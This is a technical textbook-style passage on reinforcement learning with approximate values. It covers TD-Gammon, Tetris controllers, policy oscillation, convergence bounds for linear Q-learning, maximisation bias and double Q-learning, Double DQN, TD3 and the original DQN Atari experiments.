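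## Backgammon and Tetris: improving a policy from approximate values

Fitted Q-iteration updates the policy and its values together, whereas approximate policy iteration alternates between them, as exact policy iteration does. It estimates the values of the current policy, then switches to the policy that is greedy for those estimates. Because the values are approximate, the new policy can be worse than the old one.

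The method did very well in backgammon and, for a long time, poorly in Tetris. In both games the program knows the rules, so it needs only state values. It generates the position that each legal move would produce and picks the move whose position has the highest estimated value. The next dice roll or piece comes after the move, so this one-step lookahead doesn't have to average over the possible rolls or pieces.

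### TD-Gammon

Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, far too many to store in a table. Deep search is also impractical, because each turn has 21 possible dice rolls, each with about 20 legal moves. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that relies on a learned value function instead.

The value function is a neural network with one layer of hidden units. Its inputs encode the number of checkers each player has at each location. Its four outputs estimate the chances that White or Black wins normally or wins a "gammon", which counts double. After each move, the program applies TD(λ) to each output Y:

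w ← w + α[Y(t+1) − Y(t)] Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1, …, t

There is no discounting and no reward before the end, so the TD error is the difference between successive estimates. The sum passes this error back to earlier positions, multiplying its weight by λ for each move back. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

The program plays both sides, always choosing the move it currently rates best. Because it updates the weights after every move, it never finishes evaluating any one policy. It started from random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in games between humans. Within a few thousand games it learned to hit exposed checkers and to avoid exposing its own. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games.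 Boyan (1992) reimplemented the method and confirmed Tesauro's results.

Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the inputs, which produced TD-Gammon 1.0. It and its successors played some of the world's best players:

| Version | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

These matches are too short to measure the improvement. If a typical game is won or lost by two points, luck alone shifts the average over 40 games by about 0.3 points. The later versions also searched two moves deep, so better values were not the only change.

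Experts' analysis of individual moves is better evidence. To compare two moves, they used "rollouts", in which a computer plays each resulting position to the end thousands of times. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top-ranked players, analysed dozens of the program's games this way and rated its positional judgment far above his own. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which exposes a checker to build a strong point quickly. A rollout by TD-Gammon gave better results for a different move. After a few top players won tournaments with that move, slotting almost disappeared.

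### Why backgammon suited self-play

TD-Gammon's estimates are commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and master-level choices often depend on smaller differences. Tesauro argues that the program still plays well because the errors are correlated. The candidate positions differ by only a few checkers, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount. An error that all the candidates share doesn't change the greedy choice, whatever its size. The bounds on lost return in the background section don't account for this, because they depend on the largest error in any state.

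TD-Gammon's training data also come from its own play. Temporal-difference learning is guaranteed to converge on such on-policy data when the policy is fixed and the approximator is linear. TD-Gammon meets neither condition, so this result makes its stability less surprising but doesn't guarantee it.

A program trained by greedy self-play usually risks seeing only a narrow range of positions and settling on a bad strategy that is consistent within that range. Tesauro notes that this had happened in checkers and Go. In backgammon, the dice vary the positions without deliberate exploration. The dice and the rule that pieces only move forwards unless hit also ensure that even random play eventually ends and produces a result to learn from.

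Dice also make the value function smoother. A small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. In chess, each position is theoretically a win, a loss or a draw, and moving one pawn can change the result. Finally, the network first learned roughly linear rules, such as "exposed checkers are bad", which were enough on their own to beat a typical beginner. Tesauro expected linear rules to help much less in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the other pieces.

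These are explanations after the fact, and Tesauro did not test them one at a time.

### Hill-climbing without value estimates

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that the game and the self-play mattered more than TD learning. They trained a similar network, with 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, by hill-climbing:

1. Start with a "champion" whose weights are all zero.
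2. Add random noise to the weights to make a challenger.
3. Play pairs of games with the same dice, swapping sides.
4. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, move the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

The required score rose later in training. The network's output only ranks moves, and nothing trains it to predict the result. After 100,000 rounds the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. Training against a fixed opponent worked less well than self-play, where the opponent is always of the right strength. Pollack and Blair pointed out that one roll can reverse a backgammon game until late in the game, so a weaker player often has a chance to win and learn from it.

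Tesauro (1998) replied in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* by testing the 1992 TD networks against Pubeval. They won 50.7% of games with 10 hidden units, 55.7% with 20 and 60.2% with 40. By Tesauro's conversion, the gap between 55.7% and Pollack and Blair's 40–45% is about 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When Tesauro replicated the hill-climbing method, it won at most 41% of games, and it stopped improving while the weights were still so small that the network computed an almost linear function. Pubeval is linear, so a method that had learned useful nonlinear rules should have beaten it.

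Backgammon is therefore forgiving enough for a crude method to learn a decent linear strategy, and TD learning went well beyond that. Neither side tested the effect of bootstrapping by itself, which would require training the same network with λ = 1 so that it learns only from final results.

### Tetris

In Tetris, pieces fall one at a time onto a board 10 columns wide and usually 20 rows high. Completed rows disappear, and the game ends when the stack reaches the top. Researchers measure a program's performance by the average number of rows it clears per game.

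Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis introduced a standard set of 22 features: the 10 column heights, the 9 differences between neighbouring heights, the maximum height, the number of holes and a constant. Later programs often used Pierre Dellacherie's features, which include the height at which the piece lands and the number of changes between filled and empty cells along the rows and columns.

In 1996, Bertsekas and Sergey Ioffe used the 22 features in a form of approximate policy iteration based on TD(λ). Their best policies cleared about 3,200 lines per game. A decade later, István Szita and András Lőrincz used the same features and also chose placements greedily, but searched for the weights with the cross-entropy method. This method draws many weight vectors from a normal distribution, plays games with each, and fits a new distribution to the vectors with the best scores. Szita and Lőrincz added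 noise to keep the distribution from narrowing too early. They reached about 350,000 lines.

Thiery and Scherrer combined the cross-entropy method with better features in *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross-Entropy*. Their controller averaged about 910,000 lines on the original game and about 35 million on the simplified version that most researchers use.

Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (2013), returned to policy iteration but gave the policy its own weights, separate from those of the value function. Each round of their algorithm, classification-based modified policy iteration (CBMPI), has three steps:

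1. For each board in a sample and each possible placement, simulate the placement and a few more moves under the current policy. The lines cleared plus the estimated value of the last board give Q̂(s,a).
2. Choose the new policy π from a class of simple scoring rules so as to minimise the total shortfall, Σₛ [maxₐ Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,π(s))].
3. Refit the value function to simulated returns.

The best policy from this method cleared about 51 million lines per game. On the full-size board, the method performed about as well as cross-entropy with only about a sixth as many simulated moves. The survey *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (2019) still listed an approximate dynamic programming player as the most successful.

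| Method | What it searches for | Average lines |
|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration with TD(λ), 22 features | values | 3,200 |
| Cross-entropy, 22 features | policy | 350,000 |
| Cross-entropy, better features | policy | 35 million |
| CBMPI, better features | policy, aided by values | 51 million |

The clearest comparison is between the first two rows, which use the same formula with different weights. Fitting values failed to find weights that were about 100 times better. Gabillon and colleagues conjectured that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their value functions.

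Many scoring rules produce the same good policy, because multiplying every score by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them leaves the policy unchanged. A value function, however, has to match specific numbers, and these are hard to estimate for a strong Tetris player because game lengths vary so much. If the risk of losing is roughly constant from piece to piece, the standard deviation of game length is about equal to its mean. For a policy that averages 350,000 lines, measuring a difference of 1,000 lines between two boards with a standard error of 500 would take about a million independent games from each board.

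CBMPI avoids most of this noise by comparing placements on the same board after short simulations. The value function seems to have helped without being necessary. According to one of the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper, a variant with no value function performed essentially as well as cross-entropy. That variant still estimates action values by simulation. The differences between the values of competing moves were useful, as in TD-Gammon, but the variant did not need a single formula for the value of every board to estimate them.

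### Policies that alternate

Bertsekas and Ioffe also noticed that their scores peaked after relatively few rounds and then dropped significantly, and they could not explain why. This may have happened because each new greedy policy changes the values the method has to fit, and the next fit can then lead back to an earlier, worse policy.

A two-state example by Bertsekas isolates this effect. The version below uses rewards instead of costs, with γ = 0.9. In state 1, "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there with probability 0.9, and otherwise moves it to state 2. "Go" moves it to state 2 with no reward. State 2 always leads back to state 1 with no reward. As in the earlier two-state example, the estimates are w and 2w.

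The estimated value of staying is 1 + 0.9(0.9w + 0.1 × 2w) = 1 + 0.99w, and that of going is 1.8w. The greedy policy therefore stays if w is below about 1.23 and goes otherwise. Evaluating each policy with on-policy TD(0) gives:

| Policy | True values | Estimates | Next greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | stay |
| stay | 9.17 and 8.26 | 4.35 and 8.70 | go |

The method alternates forever between the best policy and the worst. Staying makes state 1 valuable, but the formula then assigns state 2 twice the value of state 1, so going there looks better. The evaluation method is not the cause, because the best least-squares fit to the true values of "stay", w = 7.73, also leads to "go".

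If the learner instead updates after every move, as TD-Gammon does, w rises while the agent stays and falls while the agent goes. With small step sizes, w hovers around 1.23 and appears to have converged, but the policy keeps switching between staying and going, which researchers call chattering.

A smoother policy, such as softmax, can stop the switching. Softmax gives each action a probability proportional to exp(κ × its estimated value), so small changes in w cause only small changes in behaviour. In the example, a softmax policy with a large κ settles near w = 1.23 and stays about 71% of the time. It no longer oscillates, but it isn't the best policy, because its return from state 1 is about 5.3, compared with 9.17 for always staying.

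Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear SARSA converges if the policy keeps exploring and its action probabilities change slowly enough as the weights change. They note that Gordon's oscillating example fails the second condition. That condition becomes harder to meet as exploration fades, because the policy approaches the greedy one, which switches abruptly when a different action's estimate becomes the highest.

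### How much return the errors can cost

Suppose the estimated values of each policy are within ε of its true values in every state. In the long run, the largest loss compared with the best policy is then at most

2γε/(1−γ)²

To prove this, let π be the current policy and π′ the greedy policy for π's estimated values. Let D be the most that π′ can lose compared with π in any state. Replacing the best policy with π in the background section's proof for a single greedy policy gives D ≤ 2γε/(1−γ).

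Now let L and L′ be the largest losses of π and π′ compared with the best policy. With exact values, one greedy step would reduce the loss to at most γL. The errors add up to 2γε for choosing a worse action and γD for following π′ afterwards instead of π, so

L′ ≤ γL + 2γε/(1−γ)

Repeating this many times gives the bound. If the policies stop changing, so that π′ = π, D is zero and the bound improves to 2γε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.8 if the policies stop changing and 18 if they don't.

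Bruno Scherrer and Boris Lesner showed in 2012 that the larger bound is tight. Their example is an endless row of states. State 1 leads only to itself, with no reward. In every other state the agent can move one state to the left for free or pay to stay, and staying in state k costs

2ε(γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹)

The best policy always moves left and never incurs a penalty. Suppose policy iteration starts with this policy, and in round k the estimate is ε too low for state k, ε too high for state k+1 and correct everywhere else. Staying and moving left then look equally good in state k+1. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, the next round corrects that mistake but makes another in the next state, with a larger loss. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the successive losses are 1.8, 3.42, 4.88 and so on, approaching 18.

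Reaching this bound requires an error of the full size in the worst possible place every round, so the bound is usually pessimistic. Sometimes it gives no information. In the two-state example, the largest evaluation error is 4.83 and the bound is about 869, although no return can exceed 10. Scherrer and Lesner also showed that an agent can lower the bound to nearly 2γε/(1−γ) by cycling through its recent policies instead of using only the latest.

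### Why on-policy weights stay bounded

In the two-state example, the weight stays between 0 and 4.35. The theorem Gordon proved in 2000 for one-step SARSA, or SARSA(0), also covers V(0), the one-step method that learns state values while improving the policy. The theorem requires a linear approximator and allows the policy to change between episodes but not within one.

Within an episode, the algorithm is on-policy TD(0) for some policy π. In the notation of the earlier sections, the average update is −αA(w − w\*), where A is positive definite and both A and w\* depend on π. Each policy's average update therefore moves the weights towards that policy's fixed point. A finite problem has finitely many greedy policies, so a large enough ball contains all their fixed points. Far enough outside this ball, every policy's average update points inwards, so the weights stay bounded.

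Gordon considered the bound too loose to show that the estimates are useful. The proof extends to games such as backgammon, but it doesn't cover TD-Gammon because its network is nonlinear.

### Linear Q-learning with a fixed source of data

Q-learning lacks this protection when the data come from another policy, because A may not be positive definite. Melo and colleagues gave a condition under which it still converges. For every w and every non-zero vector x, the average of (φ·x)² over the actions in the data must exceed, by some margin, 2γ² times its average over the actions that are greedy for that w. The factor of 2 comes from a corrected version of the paper, and some later papers still omit it. Melo and colleagues call the condition quite restrictive. For example, if the features have the same length for all actions, the condition can hold only for γ below about 0.71.

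*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) derives a less conservative test for convergence. Each average update multiplies the error in the weights by a matrix I − αA, where A changes with the greedy actions. The joint spectral radius of these matrices is the fastest long-run growth rate per step that any sequence of them can produce. If it is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point and the average updates converge to it exponentially fast.

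The test covers every sequence, including ones the algorithm would never follow. Lee and Lim give an example with one state, two actions with features 1 and −2, and no rewards. With their settings, an update multiplies w by 0.397 if w is positive and by −1.304 if it is negative. The joint spectral radius is 1.304, so the test fails. But a negative w becomes positive after one update and then shrinks towards zero, so the algorithm always converges. The test also takes a lot of computation, because there is one matrix for each deterministic policy. With two actions, that means 8 matrices for three states and over a million for 20 states.

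### Baird's example with a different behaviour policy

Other recent results change how the agent collects data. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights of linear Q-learning stay bounded with probability 1 under a particular exploration rule, and Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²*, showed how fast their mean square falls to a bounded level. With m actions, the rule is

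π(a|s) = η/m + (1−η) exp(κQ̂(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(κQ̂(s,b))

The agent acts at random with probability η and otherwise uses softmax. Once the weight vector is longer than 1, κ is a constant κ₀ divided by the vector's length. Without this adjustment, the policy would become more sensitive to small changes in the vector's direction as the weights grew.

Meyn's result is consistent with Baird's example, in which Q-learning diverges with linear features, because the behaviour policies differ. Baird's agent chooses "dashed" with probability 6/7 whatever its estimates are, while the greedy policy chooses "solid". Meyn's result requires a small η and a large κ₀, so the agent mostly takes the actions it rates highest. The data are then nearly on-policy, and the average update points inwards when the weights are large, as in Gordon's proof.

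We can calculate how much exploration the star tolerates. Suppose the agent chooses "dashed" with probability q and "solid" is greedy at the centre. The agent then spends a fraction q of its time at the six points and 1−q at the centre. The average updates of the solid values are stable if

q(2γ − 5/3) < 5(1−q)(1−γ)

At γ = 0.99, q has to be below about 0.14 for stability, and Baird's policy is far above this limit. With η = 0.1 and a sharp softmax, the agent chooses "dashed" only about 5% of the time, so the same algorithm with the same features is stable.

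Liu and colleagues also ran unmodified Q-learning on a version of Baird's problem, and the weights stayed bounded in all 10 runs. This is weak evidence for their theorem, because in the version they describe, both actions lead to the centre, so the agent never returns to the six points, where the updates that cause the divergence happen.

Bounded weights can still give a poor policy. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best policy is NP-hard even when Q\* is linear in the given features. Convergence to a single fixed point requires stronger restrictions. Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, obtains this convergence by extending Gordon's averagers to Q-learning from a single stream of data. One map turns the weights into action values, and another turns updated action values back into weights. Both maps must be non-expansions,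 as an averager's fit is. The sampling error then shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n steps. The distance from the fixed point to Q\* still depends on how well the features can represent Q\*.

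## Roulette: why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

Q-learning can badly overestimate values even when it stores them in a table and is certain to converge. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed this with roulette. The player can make any of 170 bets or walk away, which ends the game with no payout. Almost every $1 bet loses 5.3 cents on average and returns the player to the same state. The best policy is to walk away at once, so the true value of a bet is about −$0.053.

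In each trial, van Hasselt updated all 171 actions once, with γ = 0.95. After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n on the n-th update, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a rate of 1/n^0.8, the range was $9.58 to $9.64. An agent that acts greedily on either set of estimates never leaves the table, and its true expected return is about −$1.05. Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's proposed remedy, converged much more quickly and did not significantly underestimate the bets' values.

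The first two trials show how the estimates get so high. With a learning rate of 1/n, the first update sets each estimate to that bet's result. If a bet on a single number wins, its estimate becomes $35. Every bet leads back to the same state, so in the second trial the target for every bet then includes the same inflated maximum, discounted to 0.95 × $35 = $33.25, whether or not that bet wins.

The estimates also come down very slowly. If every bet is too high by x, the target is too high by about 0.95x, so the n-th update removes a fraction 0.05/n of the excess. Even without further noise, halving the excess would take about a million times as many trials. The theorem of Watkins and Dayan still applies, but 100,000 trials are far too few for the estimates to get close to the correct values.

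### The maximum of unbiased estimates

Suppose each action a has a true value q(a) and an estimate X(a) that is correct on average. The largest estimate is at least as large as X(a) for any particular a, so its expectation is at least q(a). This is true of every action, including the best one. Therefore

E[maxₐ X(a)] ≥ maxₐ q(a)

The inequality is strict whenever another action's estimate has some chance of exceeding the best action's. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate is 1 three times out of four, and its mean is 0.5. Researchers call this maximisation bias. It is related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

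Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of the bias for m equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform on [−ε, ε]. Rescale the errors to run from 0 to 1. The probability that all m of them are below y is yᵐ, so the largest has a mean of m/(m+1). Converting back to the original scale gives an excess of

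2εm/(m+1) − ε = ε(m−1)/(m+1)

The excess is ε/3 for two actions and 0.6ε for four, and it approaches ε as the number of actions grows. It is zero if one action is so much better than the rest that its error range does not overlap theirs. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and a small one in games with few good moves.

With m = 4 and ε = 1, the maximum is 0.6 too high on average, which adds 0.6γ to the target. If the same thing happens at every step, the state before that inherits the error and adds its own. The total excess is

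0.6(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.6γ/(1−γ)

At γ = 0.99, the overestimate is 5.7 after 10 backups and 37.7 after 100, and it approaches 59.4. With rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is more than half the largest possible return.

The formula depends on independence. If all the actions in a state share the same error, the maximum picks up that error, which is zero on average, and there is no bias. Thrun and Schwartz noted that the errors of a function approximator are generally not independent and that the effect of the dependence is hard to quantify. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-Learning*, found a lower bound that doesn't need independence. If m actions are equally good, and their errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the maximum is too high by at least

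√(C/(m−1))

Suppose the largest error is M. The mean square is greatest when m−1 errors equal M and the remaining one is −(m−1)M, which makes it (m−1)M². So C ≤ (m−1)M², and therefore M ≥ √(C/(m−1)). For four actions and C = 1/3, the mean square of a uniform error on [−1, 1], the excess is at least 1/3. This result does not contradict the previous case, because requiring the errors to sum to zero rules out a shared error.

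### Bias without divergence

Maximisation bias requires both noise and a choice between actions, whereas the divergence on Baird's star requires neither. Each backup adds a limited amount of bias, and if the errors never exceed ε, discounting keeps the total below γε/(1−γ). In a table, the bias eventually disappears as the noise averages out, but it may remain with a function approximator because some of the error comes from the fit.

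The bias can change the greedy policy because it usually differs between actions; an equal excess for every action would leave the policy unchanged. Suppose one action leads to a state with a single action worth 0.5, and another leads to a state with four actions worth 0 each. If the errors are again uniform on [−1, 1] and γ = 0.99, the expected estimates are 0.495 for the first action and 0.594 for the second. The second action is worth less but has the higher estimate on average, because its estimate uses the maximum of four noisy values instead of a single one.

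Overestimation can also make states farther from a goal look better than nearer ones. If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, correct values fall by a factor of γ with each step away from it. An excess of c per backup outweighs this decline once γ exceeds 1/(1+c). With five actions and ε = 0.1, this happens above γ = 0.94. Thrun and Schwartz tested the prediction on a simulated robot with five actions, and their best approximator failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one type of neural network, estimates often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible return was 1.

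The bias also differs from deliberate optimism, which gives high values to untried actions so that the agent explores them. In roulette, Q-learning still overvalued bets it had tried 100,000 times.

### Double Q-learning

Q-learning uses the same estimates to choose the best next action and to judge its value, so an error that makes an action look best also inflates the target. Double Q-learning separates the two jobs by keeping two tables, Q₁ and Q₂:

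1. Choose an action using both tables, for example by their average, and observe the reward r and next state s′.
2. Pick one of the tables at random to update.
3. If it is Q₁, find the action a\* with the largest Q₁(s′,a\*), and move Q₁(s,a) towards r + γQ₂(s′,a\*).
4. If it is Q₂, do the same with the tables swapped.

Each experience trains only one table. If the two tables' errors are independent, Q₂'s error for a\* does not depend on Q₁'s choice of a\*. The expected value of Q₂(s′,a\*) is then the true value of a\*, which cannot exceed the true value of the best action.

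This biases the double estimate downward. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, and Q₁ ranks them wrongly 30% of the time, the expected estimate is 0.7 instead of 1. The double estimate has no bias when all the actions are equally good, which is the case where the ordinary maximum is most inflated. Roulette is close to this case, because the wrong choice costs only about five cents per play on average.

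Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to Q\* under conditions similar to Q-learning's. The difference between the tables shrinks to zero, so the targets gradually become those of ordinary Q-learning. Before then, the two tables are not fully independent, because each learns from the other's estimates. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reran a textbook example in which one action ends the episode with no reward and the other leads to noisy rewards that are slightly negative on average. Q-learning overestimated substantially, and double Q-learning still had a small positive bias.

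A method can learn a better policy without learning accurate values. In a small gridworld used by van Hasselt, each ordinary step gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was not much closer than Q-learning's to the true value of 0.36.

### Double DQN on Atari games

DQN is a form of Q-learning with a deep neural network. It computes its targets with a target network, an older copy of the main network that it refreshes periodically. Van Hasselt and colleagues used this copy as the second estimator. In their algorithm, Double DQN, the main network with weights w chooses the next action and the target network with weights w⁻ evaluates it:

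r + γQ(s′, argmaxₐ Q(s′,a; w); w⁻)

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. The games were deterministic, so random rewards could not be the cause. In a smaller experiment, they showed that a flexible approximator can create such errors by itself. They gave ten actions the same true value function and fitted a polynomial for each action to exact values at a few states. The maximum of the ten estimates was too high by 0.47 on average with polynomials of degree 6 and by 3.35 with degree 9. The degree-9 polynomials matched the samples but strayed farther from the true values between them. The average error of the double estimate was at most 0.02 in magnitude.

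Double DQN brought the estimates in the games much closer to the actual returns and raised the scores. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the results were:

| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starts, median | 93% | 115% | – |
| Usual starts, mean | 241% | 330% | – |
| Starts from human play, median | 47% | 88% | 117% |
| Starts from human play, mean | 122% | 273% | 475% |

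The first comparison favours DQN, because both algorithms used settings tuned for it. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its estimates shot up, while Double DQN was much more stable. Since only the target had changed, this is good evidence that the maximum contributed to the instability. But overestimation isn't always harmful, since DQN played Pong optimally despite it.

The two networks are also far from independent. They are identical just after each refresh, so Double DQN is then the same as DQN. The tuned version refreshed the target network a third as often, partly for this reason.

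### The minimum of two critics

When actions are continuous, such as the forces at a robot's joints, an agent cannot list them all and take the maximum. Actor-critic methods instead train a policy, the actor, to choose actions that a critic rates highly. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that this also causes overestimation, because the actor moves towards actions whose values the critic overestimates. Adapting Double DQN helped little because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks are nearly the same. Adapting double Q-learning, with two actors and two critics, worked better but left some overestimation.

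Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics towards the smaller of their two estimates:

r + γ min[Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)]

Here a′ is the actor's choice with a little noise added. For a single fixed action, this target is too low on average. If the errors are independent and uniform, the minimum is on average ε/3 below the true value, the same size as the excess for the maximum of two actions. Fujimoto and colleagues preferred this error because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates are less likely to spread. Thrun and Schwartz had already suggested using approximators biased towards low predictions.

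The table gives average returns over 10 runs on four simulated robots. All four versions include TD3's other improvements.

| Target | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| As in Double DQN | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| As in double Q-learning | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |

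Taking the minimum helped a lot on three robots but not on HalfCheetah, where the least cautious targets did slightly better. Later experiments support its use in continuous control. *ADDQ* (2025) found that a double estimator was not enough there, and taking the minimum greatly improved performance. *FastTD3* (2025) builds on TD3 to train simulated humanoid robots.

Other methods adjust how strongly they counter overestimation. Maxmin Q-learning keeps several Q-functions, takes the smallest estimate for each action, then takes the largest of these. With four equally good actions and independent uniform errors on [−1, 1], the bias is 0.6 with one Q-function, 0.19 with two and −0.07 with three. The right number therefore depends on the problem. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) compared two critics with a set of five from which the algorithm samples two at a time,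 and found that five helped slightly on the harder tasks. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) replaces the minimum with a target based on expectile loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than the other.

Underestimation can also have lasting effects. According to *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), Ren and others designed a 2021 method partly to remove non-optimal fixed points of double Q-learning, where learning could settle on the wrong values.

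### Two Q-functions that learn from each other

Double DQN trains only one Q-function, and methods that take the minimum of two critics train both on the same data and toward the same target. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) returns to the original double Q-learning algorithm and trains two Q-functions on different random batches of stored transitions. The first function's update uses its own target network to choose the next action and the second function's target network to evaluate it. The second function's update reverses these roles. The two functions share all the layers of one neural network except the last.

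Nagarajan and colleagues compared Deep Double Q-learning with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five runs per game. Deep Double Q-learning did better on 47 games and overestimated less on 42. Its interquartile mean score, the average of the middle half of the runs, was 31% higher. It also updates its network half as often, but this doesn't explain the improvement, because Double DQN did no better when they halved its update rate too.

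They then made the two Q-functions more independent. Giving each its own network reduced overestimation so much that the estimates were often too low. The score was still 23% above Double DQN's, but lower than with shared layers. In a test on 11 games, storing separate data for each function reduced overestimation further. It also lowered scores, slightly with shared layers and substantially with separate networks, possibly because each function had less varied data to learn from.

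## Atari games: Q-learning with deep networks

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind (2013) used Q-learning to train neural networks to play Atari 2600 games from the screen image and the score. They called these networks deep Q-networks, or DQN. For 20 years after TD-Gammon, many people had tried to combine reinforcement learning with neural networks in other domains. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, recalls that these attempts often ended in bad policies or diverging weights, and that most researchers went back to linear approximators. DQN has all three parts of the deadly triad, because it approximates values with a neural network, bootstraps after one step and learns off-policy, but Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their experiments.

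### The algorithm

The network's input is the last four frames, because a single frame would not show which way a ball is moving. Each frame is greyscale and 84 pixels square. Two convolutional layers detect small patterns anywhere in the image, a layer of 256 units combines them, and the output layer gives one estimated value for each action. The number of actions ranges from 4 to 18, depending on the game. The network has about 680,000 weights, and nobody designs its features by hand.

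At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Choose a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. ε falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
2. Store the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which keeps the most recent million frames.
3. Draw 32 transitions at random from the buffer.
4. For each of them, compute the target y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′; w⁻), or y = r if the game ended.
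5. Take a gradient step on the squared error (y − Q(s,a; w))², treating y as fixed.

In the 2013 algorithm, w⁻ was the current weights w. DeepMind's 2015 version introduced the target network, which made w⁻ an older copy of the weights. Between refreshes of this copy, the learner solves an ordinary regression problem, as in fitted Q-iteration. The 2015 version also clipped each TD error to between −1 and 1, so that one bad estimate could not cause a huge update.

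Drawing old transitions from a buffer is called experience replay. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for using it: each transition can contribute to many updates, random draws break up the strong correlation between successive frames, and the data is averaged over many past policies. Without replay, an agent that currently prefers to move left would train mostly on situations from the left of the screen, and its data would change abruptly if it came to prefer the right. But replayed actions come from older versions of the policy, so the algorithm has to learn off-policy.

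In training, every positive reward counted as 1 and every negative reward as −1, so that the same learning rate worked for all games. This also removed the difference between large and small rewards of the same sign.

DQN beat the earlier learning methods that used linear approximators on all seven games that Mnih and colleagues tried. It also beat an expert human player on Breakout (168 points to 31), Enduro and Pong. On Seaquest, which requires planning over longer periods, it scored 1,705 points and the human scored 28,010.

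To check stability, the researchers tracked the highest estimated value in each state, averaged over a fixed set of states. This average rose smoothly in every game, which is evidence against divergence. It doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, since later Double DQN tests found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 games.

### Removing replay and the target network

Parr reproduces an experiment from slides by David Silver, one of DQN's developers, that removed the two additions separately and together:

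| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay helped more than the target network in four games. In Seaquest, the target network alone did slightly better than replay alone, and the two together scored more than the sum of their separate scores. Each score is the agent's best average at any point in 10 million frames of training. A run that did well and then collapsed would still have a high score, so the experiment measures learning better than it measures stability.

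Replay makes the data more off-policy, but they are still much closer to on-policy than in Baird's star, because the buffer holds the agent's own recent games, in which it mostly took the actions it rated highest at the time. This may be why replay didn't do the harm that a simple reading of the deadly triad would predict.

### 336 settings on 57 games

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, tested when deep Q-learning becomes unstable by varying each part of the triad. They combined:

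- four kinds of target
- returns of 1, 3 or 10 steps
- four network sizes, with 64 to 512 units in the last hidden layer
- seven ways of sampling the replay buffer

Prioritised replay draws each transition with a probability proportional to |TD error|ᵖ. The draws are uniform when p = 0. When p = 2, a transition with ten times the error of another is drawn 100 times as often, which moves the data further from what the policy would produce. The researchers used p = 1/2, 1 and 2, each with and without an importance-sampling correction that reduces the weight of transitions drawn more often.

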